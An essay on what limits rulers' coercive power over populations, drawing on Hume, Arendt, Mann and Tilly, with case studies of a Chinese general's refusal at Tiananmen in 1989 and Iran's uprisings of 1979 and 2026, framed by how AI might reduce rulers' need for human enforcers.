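# What limits the power of states and armies over populations, and how AI could change it

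## What it means to hold power over a population

Every government rules a population that greatly outnumbers the people who work for it. Writers on politics have asked for centuries how the few manage this, and how much they depend on force. States hold most coercive power, which is the ability to make people act or stop acting by force or the threat of it. The standard definition of a state, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, includes a monopoly of the means of physical violence within a territory. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change how the few rule the many, because it may take over some of the work that soldiers, police officers and informers do.

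One argument is that this would change very little. Modern states already have nuclear weapons, standing armies, prisons and mass surveillance, and civilians cannot win a direct fight against them. On this view, states' power over the people they rule is already practically unlimited, so better machines would not increase it.

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) describes how European rulers disarmed everyone who might have fought them. In England, the Tudor monarchs broke up the great lords' bands of armed retainers and razed their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in the 1620s. By the end of that decade he was declaring a royal monopoly of force, though the crown needed another half-century to establish it. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs commanded permanent professional armies far stronger than any other armed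 body on their territory. Surveillance and administration developed later. Writing before the internet, Michael Mann (1984) observed in *The autonomous power of the state* that a modern state could tax income at source, retrieve a mass of information about everyone, and enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its domains.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, the best-known critic of the view that power comes from weapons, accepted that states are far better armed than rebels. In *On Violence* (1969), she described the gap between the state's weapons and what rebels can gather, "from beer bottles to Molotov cocktails and guns", as having always been so wide that technical improvements hardly mattered. But she concluded that weapons don't decide who holds power, because people repeatedly overthrew well-armed governments in the twentieth century.

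### Destroying people and controlling them

"Unlimited power" can mean that a state is able to kill any part of the population it rules, or that it can control that population by getting people to do what the ruler wants from day to day. A large nuclear arsenal gives a state the power to kill on that scale, or close to it, but does very little to help it control people.

Suppose a government with nuclear weapons faces a general strike in its largest port. It could destroy the port and everyone in it within the hour, but it would lose the dockers and the customs revenue, and fallout would spread over districts that had stayed loyal. The strikers can work this out too, so the threat has little effect on them. The government wants several thousand people to unload ships carefully, day after day. It cannot use a warhead to single out the organisers or to detect whether a docker is working slowly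 on purpose.

Arendt thought that modern weapons had become too destructive for any political goal to justify using them in war, and she quoted the Russian physicist Andrei Sakharov, who called thermonuclear war a means of universal suicide. Both had wars between states in mind, where a nuclear threat only has to keep the other side from attacking. To govern a population, however, a state needs living people who continue to pay taxes, work and obey.

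Mann similarly argues that armies in general have two radii of power. Within the shorter one, an army can control everyday behaviour, but this takes so much organised coercion and so many supplies that it works only near the troops, in pockets and along the main routes, and it never gave armies much control over peasant farming. Within the much longer one, an army can only punish, but fear of a punitive expedition can make distant people hand over tribute, perform acts of submission and not revolt. His modern example was the Falklands War of 1982, in which Britain could defeat the Argentine regime, and could have done so again, but could not provide a political future for the islands by military means.

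The number of people a state could kill is a poor measure of how many will obey it, but that doesn't make populations safe. A ruler needs living subjects only to the extent that he wants something from them. One who wants land without its inhabitants, or wants a minority gone, loses little by killing them. Killing some people is also a common way of controlling the rest.

### Servants and guards

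The classical explanation of obedience comes from Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550. La Boétie asked how a tyrant with only two eyes and two hands could rule a million people. He answered that the subjects themselves supply the people who spy on them and beat them, and the revenue that pays for it. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, arguing that they did not need to attack the tyrant, only to stop supporting him.

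This is terrible advice for an individual. A peasant who resolves alone to serve no more is beaten or hanged, and his neighbours learn not to follow his example. La Boétie often writes as though a million people had a single will.

The later pages of the tract are better because La Boétie stops addressing the people as a mass and looks at who does the tyrant's work. Four or five men, perhaps six, have direct access to the tyrant and share in the plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand who run provinces and handle money, and so on down until hundreds of thousands or even millions are tied to the tyrant. The ruler subdues some subjects by means of others, much as a woodcutter splits a log with a wedge of the same wood. La Boétie thought the guards at the palace gate were mostly for show, and he says more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers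 than were saved by their guards. So tyranny depends on cooperation, but some people provide far more of it than others, and those who provide the most do so for a share of the proceeds.

A small armed minority can rule a majority that hates it, provided the majority cannot coordinate. Suppose a garrison of a hundred men holds a town of ten thousand. If the whole town rushed the barracks, the garrison would lose. But the first fifty people through the gate would die, so everyone would rather let others go first, and nobody knows whether the others will come at all. The townspeople therefore stay at home, but they have not consented to the garrison's rule in any meaningful sense.

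The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, accepts most of this but argues that governors have only opinion to support them, because the governed outnumber them and so always have force on their side. An Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", whatever they felt about it. But the sultan had to lead his mamelukes, the slave soldiers who guarded him, "like men", and so did the emperor with his praetorian guard. In the imagined town, no second garrison forces the hundred men to obey their captain. If one did, something would have to make that garrison obey too, so eventually a ruler has to rely on people who could turn on him but choose not to.

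Hume argues that two kinds of opinion keep people obedient. Opinion of interest is the belief that this government is as useful as any other that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is the belief that the ruler is entitled to power or that owners are entitled to their property. Pay and fear secure obedience only when people already hold these opinions. A guard serves for pay only if he expects his paymaster to be in office on pay day. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people himself, so people fear him because they assume that others accept his rule, which Hume calls the "presumed opinion of others".

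That phrase describes both the townsman who stays at home because he assumes everyone else will, and the soldier who loathes his captain but fires anyway because he assumes the man next to him would shoot him if he refused. Hume therefore establishes something weaker than willing consent. A ruler needs a loyal core of people he can count on to use violence against fellow citizens, and they must at least believe that the others in the core will keep obeying. Because each member is watching the rest, this belief can last for decades and then fail within hours. Hume doesn't indicate how large the core has to be, which is the number that matters for a ruler who might replace some of its members with machines.

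### Arendt's distinction and her exception

Arendt built a theory on the same observation. She defines power as the human ability to act together. It belongs to a group, lasts as long as the group stays together, and depends on numbers. This is nearly the opposite of coercive power, which is closer to what she calls violence. Violence depends on implements, and a few people with good enough ones can use it against many. She says a government's superiority in violence is absolute, but only while soldiers and police are prepared to use their weapons. When they no longer are, the weapons change hands, as happened within hours in the Hungarian revolution.

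Arendt gives other examples of this dependence. Slaves outnumbered their masters, who kept control more through organised solidarity with one another than through superior arms. In May 1968, when student protests had shaken the French state, President Charles de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals there and won their support by making concessions. Arendt remarks that he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

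Some of this is true by definition, because if power means acting in concert, a gun cannot create it. But the claim that rulers who rely on violence depend on a group of people willing to carry it out, and that this dependence limits what they can do, could turn out to be false.

Arendt concedes that the limit may be loose. If Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, she writes, the outcome would have been "massacre and submission", and submission is a form of control. She replies that terror also weakens the victor. It works by breaking every bond between subjects, until anyone they meet may be an informer, and in the end the police turn on the regime's own supporters. She believed that Stalin's successors relaxed his system because they saw that it was leading to the paralysis of the whole country, though not to an uprising. That is a guess about their motives, and the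 source she recommends on the inner life of the regime is a novel, Solzhenitsyn's *The First Circle*. Even if she was right, the paralysis took a very long time to arrive, too long to help the people the terror killed first.

"No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed", she writes, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Only robot soldiers could change this, she argues, by removing the human factor altogether. She took the idea from M. W. Thring, who predicted in a 1968 collection on future weapons that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was far too soon.

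The exception is that one man at a push button could use robot soldiers to "destroy whomever he pleased". Rulers never lacked the means to destroy, but a robot could aim better than a warhead, and that makes a large difference. A machine that can find the organisers of the port strike and stand over the remaining dockers comes much closer to control than a bomb does, and it needs no guard who might change his mind. How far it would free a ruler from relying on other people depends on what else machines could do, such as informing on the neighbours or collecting the taxes.

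### Reach, and what rulers paid for it

Running a country takes more than guards, and Mann's best-known distinction is between the despotic and infrastructural power of states. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with Lewis Carroll's queen, who can have a person beheaded by shouting "off with his head", but only if he is at hand. In most historical states, a subject who was out of sight was hard to reach. A modern state can reach him wherever he is, though its rulers may have no authority to behead anyone. Classifying states as high or low on each kind of power gives four types.

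| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Mann doubts that a state can fully combine the reach of a modern tax office with a Roman emperor's freedom to act without negotiation, as the claim that states are already all-powerful tends to assume. He suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some reach in exchange for that freedom, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He offers no figures, but his suggestion is plausible, because people who have some say may volunteer information and effort that a dictator has to extract.

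Low despotic power also protects some people better than others. Mann notes that every infrastructurally strong state, democracies included, is strong against individuals and weaker groups. He calls the capitalist democracies feeble in relation to dominant groups, at least compared with most historical states. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime.

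Mann concludes from history that new techniques do not automatically favor the ruler, and that virtually none belongs necessarily to the state or to society. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool of temple storehouses and then of imperial bureaucracies. Simpler alphabets later spread to traders, village priests and loose federations of small city-states, which came to rival the empires. Techniques also moved from society to the state, as when the Soviet state took over methods of accounting and surveillance similar to those that capitalist firms had pioneered.

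Tilly argues that rulers with armies negotiated with their subjects because armies were expensive. A lord who wanted to win wars needed men, arms, food, lodging and transport, or the money to buy them, and he had to get them from the people he ruled. To collect them he built tax agencies, courts and police, and in doing so he removed or bought off local rivals. But in any state larger than a small city-state, no monarch could govern by armed force alone or afford enough staff to deal directly with ordinary subjects. Before the French Revolution, all European governments relied to some degree on local magnates, who might side with a rebellion.

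So people whom the ruler needed could force him to make concessions. Where they resisted vigorously, authorities granted guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which constrained later rulers. Resistance from below had much more effect when part of the elite joined it. For example, because the gentry mobilised against Charles I, the English Revolution of 1640 changed institutions in a way that none of the rebellions under the Tudors had.

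Creditors had leverage as well. Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522 to fight Charles V. By the death of Louis XIV in 1715, war borrowing had brought the royal debt to about 3 billion francs, or roughly eighteen years of revenue. Between those dates, the crown failed to pay what it owed on its Paris bonds, which helped push the city's bourgeoisie into opposition during the Fronde, the revolts of the mid-seventeenth century.

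Tilly warns that his essay is a sketch of an argument, with "no evidence worthy of the name". His most useful comparison is with countries that became independent in the twentieth century. Many got their weapons and military training from a foreign patron, so their armies never had to bargain with the population and came to overshadow every other organisation in the country. If that is right, rulers were constrained because they needed something from the population, and the constraint weakens when they can get it elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the point to states that would get most of their revenue from taxing AI profits and so would have little reason to represent their citizens.

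### What coercion uses up

These arguments are easier to test if "cooperation" is divided into labour and consent. Coercion requires labour because people have to patrol the streets, drive the prisoners and keep the files, and while they do so they are unavailable for other work. It also requires consent, above all from the people who do this work. They can withhold it by defecting, which means openly refusing orders, deserting or changing sides, or by shirking, which means appearing to obey while doing the job slowly, badly or only in part. Shirking is much harder for a ruler to detect. The wider public's consent matters where the ruler needs its taxes, votes or recruits.

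Coercion also requires information, because a police force that does not know who organised a strike can only punish at random. It requires money, and a shortage of it constrained the kings of France. It also requires legal authority. Tilly borrows a cynical definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, as the probability that other authorities will back up a given authority's decisions. Legitimacy in this sense has little to do with whether the victim thinks the order is just. An officer who receives an order looks to the ministry, the courts and perhaps parliament, and if they disown it, he has a reason to refuse and some protection when he does.

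Rulers can substitute these five for one another. Money hires more labour, good information lets a small force do the work of a large one, and fear of informers can replace willingness. A shortage of one therefore limits a ruler only if the others cannot make up for it. For example, a general who refuses an order limits the ruler only if no other general will carry it out.

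## Beijing, 1989: a general refuses and his army goes in without him

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters, and his superiors sent the troops in under someone else. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. Since April, students, workers and others had been gathering in Beijing's Tiananmen Square to call for free expression, democratic reform and an end to corruption. On 17 May Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided to impose martial law. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary of the Communist Party, accepted the decision as legitimate but would not enforce it himself.

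For decades, outsiders knew of Xu's refusal only from interviews and rumour. In November 2025, six hours of video from his secret court-martial appeared online. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates the footage to 17 March 1990. In The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), two historians of the protests say they see no reason to doubt that it is genuine.

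### The order and Xu's objections

Xu was in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones when the Beijing Military Region called him in on 18 May. His staff offered to send the army's political commissar, the Party's representative in the command, but the region insisted on Xu. At about four in the afternoon, three senior officers gave him the order orally. The presiding judge later read out Xu's handwritten notes of the meeting, which appear in China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025), a Chinese transcript of the trial. The plan called for 50,000 men from five formations, including 15,000 from the 38th with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. They were to carry weapons but try to avoid shooting and deaths. The planners were already worried about reluctant soldiers before any general had refused. They wanted commanders to leave behind new recruits and anyone they suspected might cause problems,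 and to tell the soldiers no more than necessary.

Xu told the three officers that this was a mass political event and needed a political solution. He thought that if the leadership had to use force, the police and the Beijing garrison would be enough, and that if it insisted on field troops, it should hold them outside the city as a deterrent. In a battle the lines are clear, he said, but in Beijing good people and bad people, soldiers and civilians, would be mixed together. He asked whom his men were supposed to hit, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. The officers answered that they would all share the responsibility, but Xu replied that it would fall on whoever was directly in charge.

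He also questioned how the leadership had reached the decision. By his own account, he suggested that the Politburo, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, through which the Party commands the armed forces, should discuss it properly. He added that the National People's Congress, China's legislature, could discuss it too, since the constitution now made the army part of the state. He denied the prosecutors' accusation that he had also said such an order should come from the state and not from the Party.

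The historian Joseph Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, suspects that Xu was telling the truth about this, because a general of his background was unlikely to question the Party's command of the army. But Xu had named the Congress, the one body that might have disowned the order. Any mention of it was dangerous in May 1989, because it was not in session and many in the Party hoped that an emergency session would settle the crisis peacefully.

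The published transcripts differ on how flatly he refused. In the indictment, as translated in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu says that he cannot carry out such a task "regardless of the weapons". In the Chinese text from China Digital Times, he says that he cannot carry it out with weapons, which leaves open whether he would have gone in without them. The Chinese wording is more plausible because it matches a witness's account of the same remark, even as translated in the English version, and fits Xu's argument in court that troops sent to the city before 4 May were unarmed, so clashes would not have caused serious bloodshed. Xu himself remembered only asking how anyone could carry out such a task.

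Neither text is fully reliable. China Digital Times transcribed poor audio with the help of an AI model, and the two versions give the region's chief of staff different names. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) states in its introduction that Xu refused to sign the deployment order, but according to the trial testimony, the order was oral and Xu had only suggested that a written one would be better.

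### What he did next, and what happened to him

Under pressure from the three officers, Xu telephoned the 38th's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, and passed on the order, adding that he disagreed with it and did not want to take part. That evening he rang the region's commissar, asked not to be contacted about the matter again, and went back to hospital.

In court, Xu said that the 38th had to carry out the order and that only he, as an individual, had been unwilling to take part. When the presiding judge asked what it meant for a commander not to take part, Xu conceded that it meant not executing the order. But he doubted that he had told his superiors to find someone else, because even without its commander the army still had a deputy commander, a political commissar and a chief of staff.

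But his colleagues did not want to go without him. The 38th's Party committee met and resolved to win him back, and Wang told him that he could leave the detailed work to others as long as he joined the main activities. On 19 May Xu gave in and issued instructions on how to prepare. Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had already decided the night before to strip him of his command.

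Torigian thinks Yang had good reasons to keep the general. A commander who had wavered and then gone in would have ended the rumours about the 38th and shared the responsibility for whatever followed. But he might have wavered again at a worse moment, and other commanders might have copied him. Yang chose to make an example of him, and senior leaders cut off the general's contact with the 38th's officers.

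The authorities formally dismissed Xu on 23 May and arrested him in January 1990. Prosecutors charged him by applying, by analogy, a law against disobeying orders in wartime. Xu called the analogy forced because martial law was not a war. He also cited the Party's 1980 rules, which required members to carry out decisions they disagreed with, except in an emergency where doing so would immediately cause serious consequences. The court sentenced him to five years in prison. He died in 2021.

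### From blocked streets to live fire

The 38th set off without Xu on the afternoon of 19 May. Torigian describes the march in an interview on the bumingbai podcast, *唐志学:解读38军军长徐勤先庭审,他为何六四抗命?*, drawing on a book by Zhang Wanshu, a former journalist at the state news agency. Crowds filled the avenue west of the square and held up the column for more than nine hours. At about one in the morning, most of the soldiers turned into nearby military compounds while residents applauded and shouted "Long live the People's Liberation Army!"

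Other units fared no better. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) draws on an interview with Chen Guang, who was a 17-year-old soldier from rural Henan when his convoy of 10,000 men came to a halt on 20 May. For three days, residents and students brought the soldiers food, took them to the toilet and argued with them. Commanders worried about the men's loyalty and ordered a withdrawal. Soldiers and protesters exchanged addresses, and some wept. Armies often use troops from elsewhere against a crowd because they have no friends or relatives in it, but Chen's unit had made friends there within three days.

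The leadership responded with more troops and more preparation. Jacobs and Buckley, who used internal army documents held at Princeton University, report that the army mobilised 180,000 to 250,000 soldiers from across the country to enforce martial law. For about ten days, officers in camps on the edge of Beijing had their men study Deng's speeches and told them that a subversive minority was trying to overthrow the Party. The 38th's officers had to assemble, condemn Xu and pledge obedience.

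This didn't remove the doubts. On 31 May General Yang Baibing told officers that some comrades were baffled that so many members of the public had joined the demonstrations. Some feared a repeat of the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s, when Mao had drawn the army into factional fights that later ruined many officers' careers. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator, recalled that his unit still had instructions not to fire first.

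On 3 June the troops received orders to take the square by early the next day "at any cost". According to Wu Renhua, a historian who took part in the protests, the leaders approved live fire at around 9:30 or 10 that night. They passed the decision down orally, without guidance on when or at whom to shoot, and it probably did not reach every unit. The soldiers also lacked tear gas, shields and other riot gear. Wang Yongli, who rode with the 38th, said that civilians threw bricks and attacked vehicles with iron bars, and that frightened and furious soldiers fired first into the air and then into the crowd. He did not remember anyone giving an order to shoot. Xu had asked who would be held responsible for any deaths, and the vague orders made that hard to determine.

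Estimates of the death toll vary widely:

- The Chinese government put it at about 300, many of them soldiers.
- Jacobs and Buckley give a range of estimates for civilians alone, from the hundreds to more than 1,000.
- The New York Times wrote in 2025 of hundreds of unarmed people killed and, by some estimates, thousands, without naming who had made the higher ones.

Nobody can settle the death toll while the authorities censor the subject and, as Human Rights Watch notes, give the families of the dead no information.

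Under its new commander, the 38th became notorious for shooting bystanders as well as people who resisted. Torigian says he doesn't know whether fewer people would have died if Xu had led it. A reluctant officer who steps aside avoids taking part in the killing, but his replacement may be less reluctant.

### Why one refusal was not enough

The leadership could replace Xu without breaking up his army. The 38th kept its other commanders and its Party committee, and Xu had passed the order on to them himself. His lawyers asked for leniency on these grounds, arguing that "passive non-execution" differed from obstructing the troops or inciting rebellion. The same restraint made his refusal easy to work around. If he had kept the order from his staff or persuaded them to refuse too, the leadership would have had to find and trust a whole new headquarters within a day, or do without its best unit.

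A refusal can also work by spreading to other officers, but only if they hear of it while they can still act. The leadership made this difficult. Wu suggests that it may have summoned generals one at a time so they could not share their concerns. Zhang Gang, a former Party researcher, said that Deng and his allies disconnected many of the telephones that senior officials used to speak to one another. Seven retired generals signed a petition against using the army, but nobody was sure where the circulating copies came from, which weakened their effect.

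News of Xu's refusal got out anyway, and the students heard it almost at once. But by the time it reached soldiers in other units, it had become a rumour that the 38th's officers had resigned en masse, or that the whole army had refused to enter Beijing. Soldiers who believe that an elite army has refused may feel free to refuse as well, so Hume's "presumed opinion of others" could have worked against the leadership. The rumour frightened some soldiers instead. On the night of 3 June, Li took a semi-automatic rifle and extra ammunition in case his division had to fight the 38th, since he couldn't tell from the rumour whether its soldiers would shoot at him.

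Resistance arguably came closer to succeeding than this suggests. The army first tried to enter the city on 19 May but did not take the square until 4 June. The leadership eventually mobilised several times the 50,000 men originally planned, which Jacobs and Buckley attribute partly to the alarm Xu had caused. On 24 May Yang Shangkun told the Central Military Commission that he trusted the heads of the military regions but wondered about officers at army level and below. Liu Yazhou, a prominent military commissar, later said that if even one soldier had stepped forward on the square, events could have spun out of control.

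Xu's refusal contributed little to the delay, though. His army marched the day after he refused, and residents stopped it. They could do so because the soldiers had instructions to avoid shooting, which the leadership could change whenever it was willing to kill people. The two weeks might have mattered if the Congress had met and rejected martial law, but it did not meet, and the army used the time to prepare its men.

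Events on the night of 3 June and the next morning are better evidence that refusal could have spread. When Xu Feng, commander of the 116th Division, learned of the bloodshed, he kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio was broken. At about seven the next morning, crowds stopped more than a hundred vehicles of the 28th Group Army at Muxidi, west of the square, where some of the worst killing had taken place. The soldiers did not believe that the army had fired on civilians until people brought them bloodstained clothes from a nearby hospital. Some then tore off their insignia or threw their rifles into the moat. At around half past twelve, loudspeakers on a helicopter broadcast an order to strike back at anyone who blocked the army, but the 28th didn't advance and eventually withdrew. The 28th's two senior officers lost their field commands that November and moved to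 lesser provincial posts.

By then other units had already taken the square. The soldiers of the 28th refused because they had seen proof of a massacre, so their refusal came too late to prevent it. If several of the generals who received orders on 18 May had refused together, the leadership would have had a far harder problem. But each would have had to risk refusing on a prediction that there would be a massacre, without knowing what the others would do.

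Torigian compares this with Moscow in August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power and the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, called off an assault on Boris Yeltsin's headquarters. Torigian finds no evidence that the troops would have disobeyed. In his account, Yazov backed out because he suspected that the other plotters wanted the army to do the dirty work and then take the blame. Deng, by contrast, had said that the history books could blame him if martial law proved a great mistake. Officers in Beijing, unlike Yazov, could therefore expect the man who gave the order to remain in charge and stand by it.

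## Iran in 1979 and 2026: an army that stopped fighting and a force that fired

Xu Qinxian refused almost alone, so China's leaders could replace him within days. In Iran ten years earlier, disobedience spread so far that on 11 February 1979 the army's commanders declared the armed forces neutral, and the monarchy fell the same day. In January 2026, Iran's rulers faced another uprising, which reached every province. This time the security forces shot into the crowds two nights in a row and cleared the streets.

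In both uprisings, merchants, students and workers demanded the end of the regime, and many looked to an exile to lead them. The exile was Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini in 1978 and Reza Pahlavi, whose father, the Shah, had lost his throne to Khomeini, in 2026. The regimes' armed forces were very different, and so were the orders they received.

### Desertion under the Shah

Mohammad Reza Shah Pahlavi commanded about 400,000 men armed with some of the newest weapons the United States would sell. Most of the army's privates were conscripts. They shared a religion, and often a background, with the people they faced. They would soon be civilians again whether or not the Shah stayed in power.

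On 8 September 1978, troops fired on a crowd in Tehran's Jaleh Square, hours after the government had declared martial law. The opposition said thousands had died. Emadeddin Baghi, an Iranian researcher who later studied the files of the Islamic Republic's Martyrs Foundation, counted 88 people killed in the city that day, 64 of them at the square. But Iranians believed the higher figures at the time, and the massacre made compromise with the Shah much harder.

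Workers at the Tehran refinery struck the next day. By the end of October, strikes had spread to the southern oilfields, the banks and the civil service, and oil output had fallen to a fraction of normal. In November the Shah appointed a military government, which sent soldiers into the oilfields, arrested strike leaders and raised production for a few weeks. In December the workers walked out again and exports stopped. The state depended on oil revenue, and although soldiers could occupy a pumping station, few of them could run one.

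Khomeini, then living outside Paris, told his followers to win the soldiers over instead of attacking them, and he urged the soldiers to desert. Demonstrators put flowers in rifle barrels and called the conscripts their brothers. On 11 December, soldiers of the Imperial Guard, the Shah's most trusted troops, shot about a dozen officers at a Tehran barracks. Some estimates of desertions in the last weeks are as high as about a thousand men a day.

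The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979. On the night of 9 February, at a base in eastern Tehran, Imperial Guards attacked air force technicians who had declared their support for Khomeini. Guerrillas and civilians came to help the technicians, took weapons from the armoury and then captured police stations. On the morning of 11 February the senior commanders met, declared the army neutral in the political conflict and ordered the troops back to barracks.

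The sociologist Charles Kurzman argues in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) that the army was still largely intact until near the end, but that protests and strikes overwhelmed it. The Shah never ordered all-out killing. He alternated between concessions and force, and the general who headed his military government told the American ambassador that the country was lost because the king could not make up his mind. Baghi counted about 2,800 protesters killed over more than a year of revolution. Nobody knows whether the conscripts would have obeyed an order to kill more people than that in two nights.

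### The nights of 8 and 9 January 2026

The second uprising grew much faster. On 28 December 2025, merchants in Tehran closed their shops over inflation and the collapse of the currency. Protests spread to some 200 towns and cities, and the UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026) calls them the country's largest since 1979. On 6 January Pahlavi asked people everywhere to come out at 8 p.m. on the 8th and 9th, so the security forces also knew when to expect them.

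The most important force was the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from the regular army and has its own paramilitary force, the Basij. The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance* (2026) draws on two former Guards and other informants to describe a four-stage protocol for unrest. In the first three stages, the authorities may bring in the Basij and sometimes allow security forces to shoot pellets. In the fourth, they block communications, permit military-grade weapons and put the Guards firmly in charge. Iran's leaders had previously resisted using the fourth stage widely, but moved to it after Pahlavi's call and threats of new American and Israeli strikes.

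By the morning of 8 January, security forces had taken up positions on bridges and rooftops and in the main squares. Others waited inside hospitals to arrest the wounded. Ordinary policing failed that evening. In Tehran, police fired plastic pellets at a crowd marching towards the interior ministry, but the crowd kept coming. In Zarrinshahr, a conservative town of 55,000, protesters surged into the governor's headquarters. Then mobile phones stopped working, and soon afterwards shooting began in many places at about the same time.

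Witnesses in Tehran, Karaj and Fardis saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026). On 9 January, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to end the protests "without any restraint". The killing had started the evening before, at nearly the same time across the country, so the leadership had probably authorised it earlier.

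The blackout hid the shooting from the outside world and from people in other cities, and it kept Iranians from warning one another or calling for help. It may also have helped keep the security forces together. In Beijing, rumours that troops had refused orders reached other units even though many officials' telephones were cut off. An Iranian policeman with doubts on the night of 8 January had little chance of hearing whether anyone else had stopped shooting.

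The UN mission's witnesses identified Guards, uniformed Basij, plainclothes agents and police special forces at the protest sites. The special forces' commander said police had used no firearms, only water cannon, paintball guns and flashbangs. Ynetnews' *Cracks behind the uniforms* reports that the regular army guarded sensitive sites, which freed the Guards to confront the protesters. It puts the Guards at around 290,000 men and the active Basij at up to 700,000, but says elite Guards units, intelligence agencies and riot police bear the main responsibility in a crisis. The regime therefore had a much smaller loyal core than those totals suggest, but it did not need every conscript to shoot.

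Foreign fighters may have helped. In the Iran Human Rights report *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026), an eyewitness in Karaj said that some of the gunmen spoke Arabic, and a source in the Kurdish region described officers who spoke no Farsi. CNN reported on 15 January, citing one Iraqi source, that nearly 5,000 Iraqi militiamen had crossed into Iran. This evidence is weak, especially since some Iranians speak Arabic as their first language. But bringing in foreigners would fit the common practice of using outsiders against a crowd.

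The killings suppressed the protests, at least for a time. The Home Office bulletin records much smaller protests between 11 and 13 January, and only one from the 14th to the 28th. In 1978, strikes had months to spread after the September shootings, whereas the 2026 massacre came only eleven days after the first shop closures.

### The death toll

Estimates of the death toll differ by more than a factor of ten. The main counts come from the government, Iran Human Rights, and HRANA, the news agency of the monitoring group Human Rights Activists in Iran. The highest estimates come from Time, The Guardian and Iran International, a London-based Persian-language broadcaster.

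| Deaths | Who gave the figure, and when (2026) | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 3,117 | Iranian government, 21 January | Official count, including security forces and 690 people it called "rioters" |
| At least 3,428 | Iran Human Rights, 14 January | Protesters only, from verified cases and health ministry sources |
| 7,007 | HRANA, 23 February | A list of names, including 207 members of the security forces, with 11,744 more cases under review |
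| 30,304 | Time, 25 January | A surgeon's tally of civilian hospital records for 8 and 9 January |
| Possibly over 30,000 | The Guardian, 27 January | A medical network's guess that officials registered under a tenth of deaths |
| About 36,500 | Iran International, 25 January | A Guards intelligence report that the broadcaster did not publish |

Earlier in February, HRANA's running total was 7,015, slightly above its final list. HRANA's count is the best minimum because it is based on named people. Outsiders cannot check the records behind the highest figures. Health ministry sources told Iran Human Rights that about 3,500 people died between 8 and 12 January, but the hospital tally in Time is almost nine times as high for only two of those days.

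The UN mission revisited the death toll in September. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026), the mission could not establish a definitive figure but had "strong grounds to believe" that it was significantly higher than the official one. The mission also concluded that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity, including murder and torture. Even HRANA's list contains more than twice as many dead protesters as Baghi counted for the entire earlier revolution.

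### What is known of refusals

Some members of the security forces refused, but the known cases are few and hard to confirm. A Guards member told Ynetnews, through an intermediary, that he had stopped reporting for duty later in January. He had known about the shoot-to-kill orders, but the brutality still shocked him, and some of his relatives were among the wounded or missing. A Tehran policeman said that many of his colleagues were close to psychological collapse. *He Was Ordered to Kill Iranian Protesters* (2026), from the partisan American outlet Townhall, repeats one rights group's claim that a court sentenced a soldier named Javid Khales to death for refusing to fire.

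Immediately after 8 January, the Guards' intelligence organisation publicly warned against "insubordination, desertion or disobedience". The warning shows that the organisation feared defection, but not that anyone defected. Pahlavi had claimed that 50,000 military and security personnel had declared their loyalty to him. If they existed, they did nothing visible to stop the shooting, and his critics asked where they had been.

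There may also have been much more shirking than anyone has reported, since a policeman who aimed wide or arrived late had good reason to keep quiet, but whatever shirking there was did not save the crowds.

### Why soldiers stay or leave

Political scientists have compared many uprisings to find out when armies defect. Zoltan Barany, in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), looks for causes inside the army, in its relations with the state and with society, and abroad. Researchers often emphasize conscription, because conscripts come from the general population and soon return to it. This explanation fits 1979 well, but Iran still had conscription in 2026, and some conscripts serve in the police and the Guards. The difference was that the rulers could now give the most violent work to units they had chosen for it.

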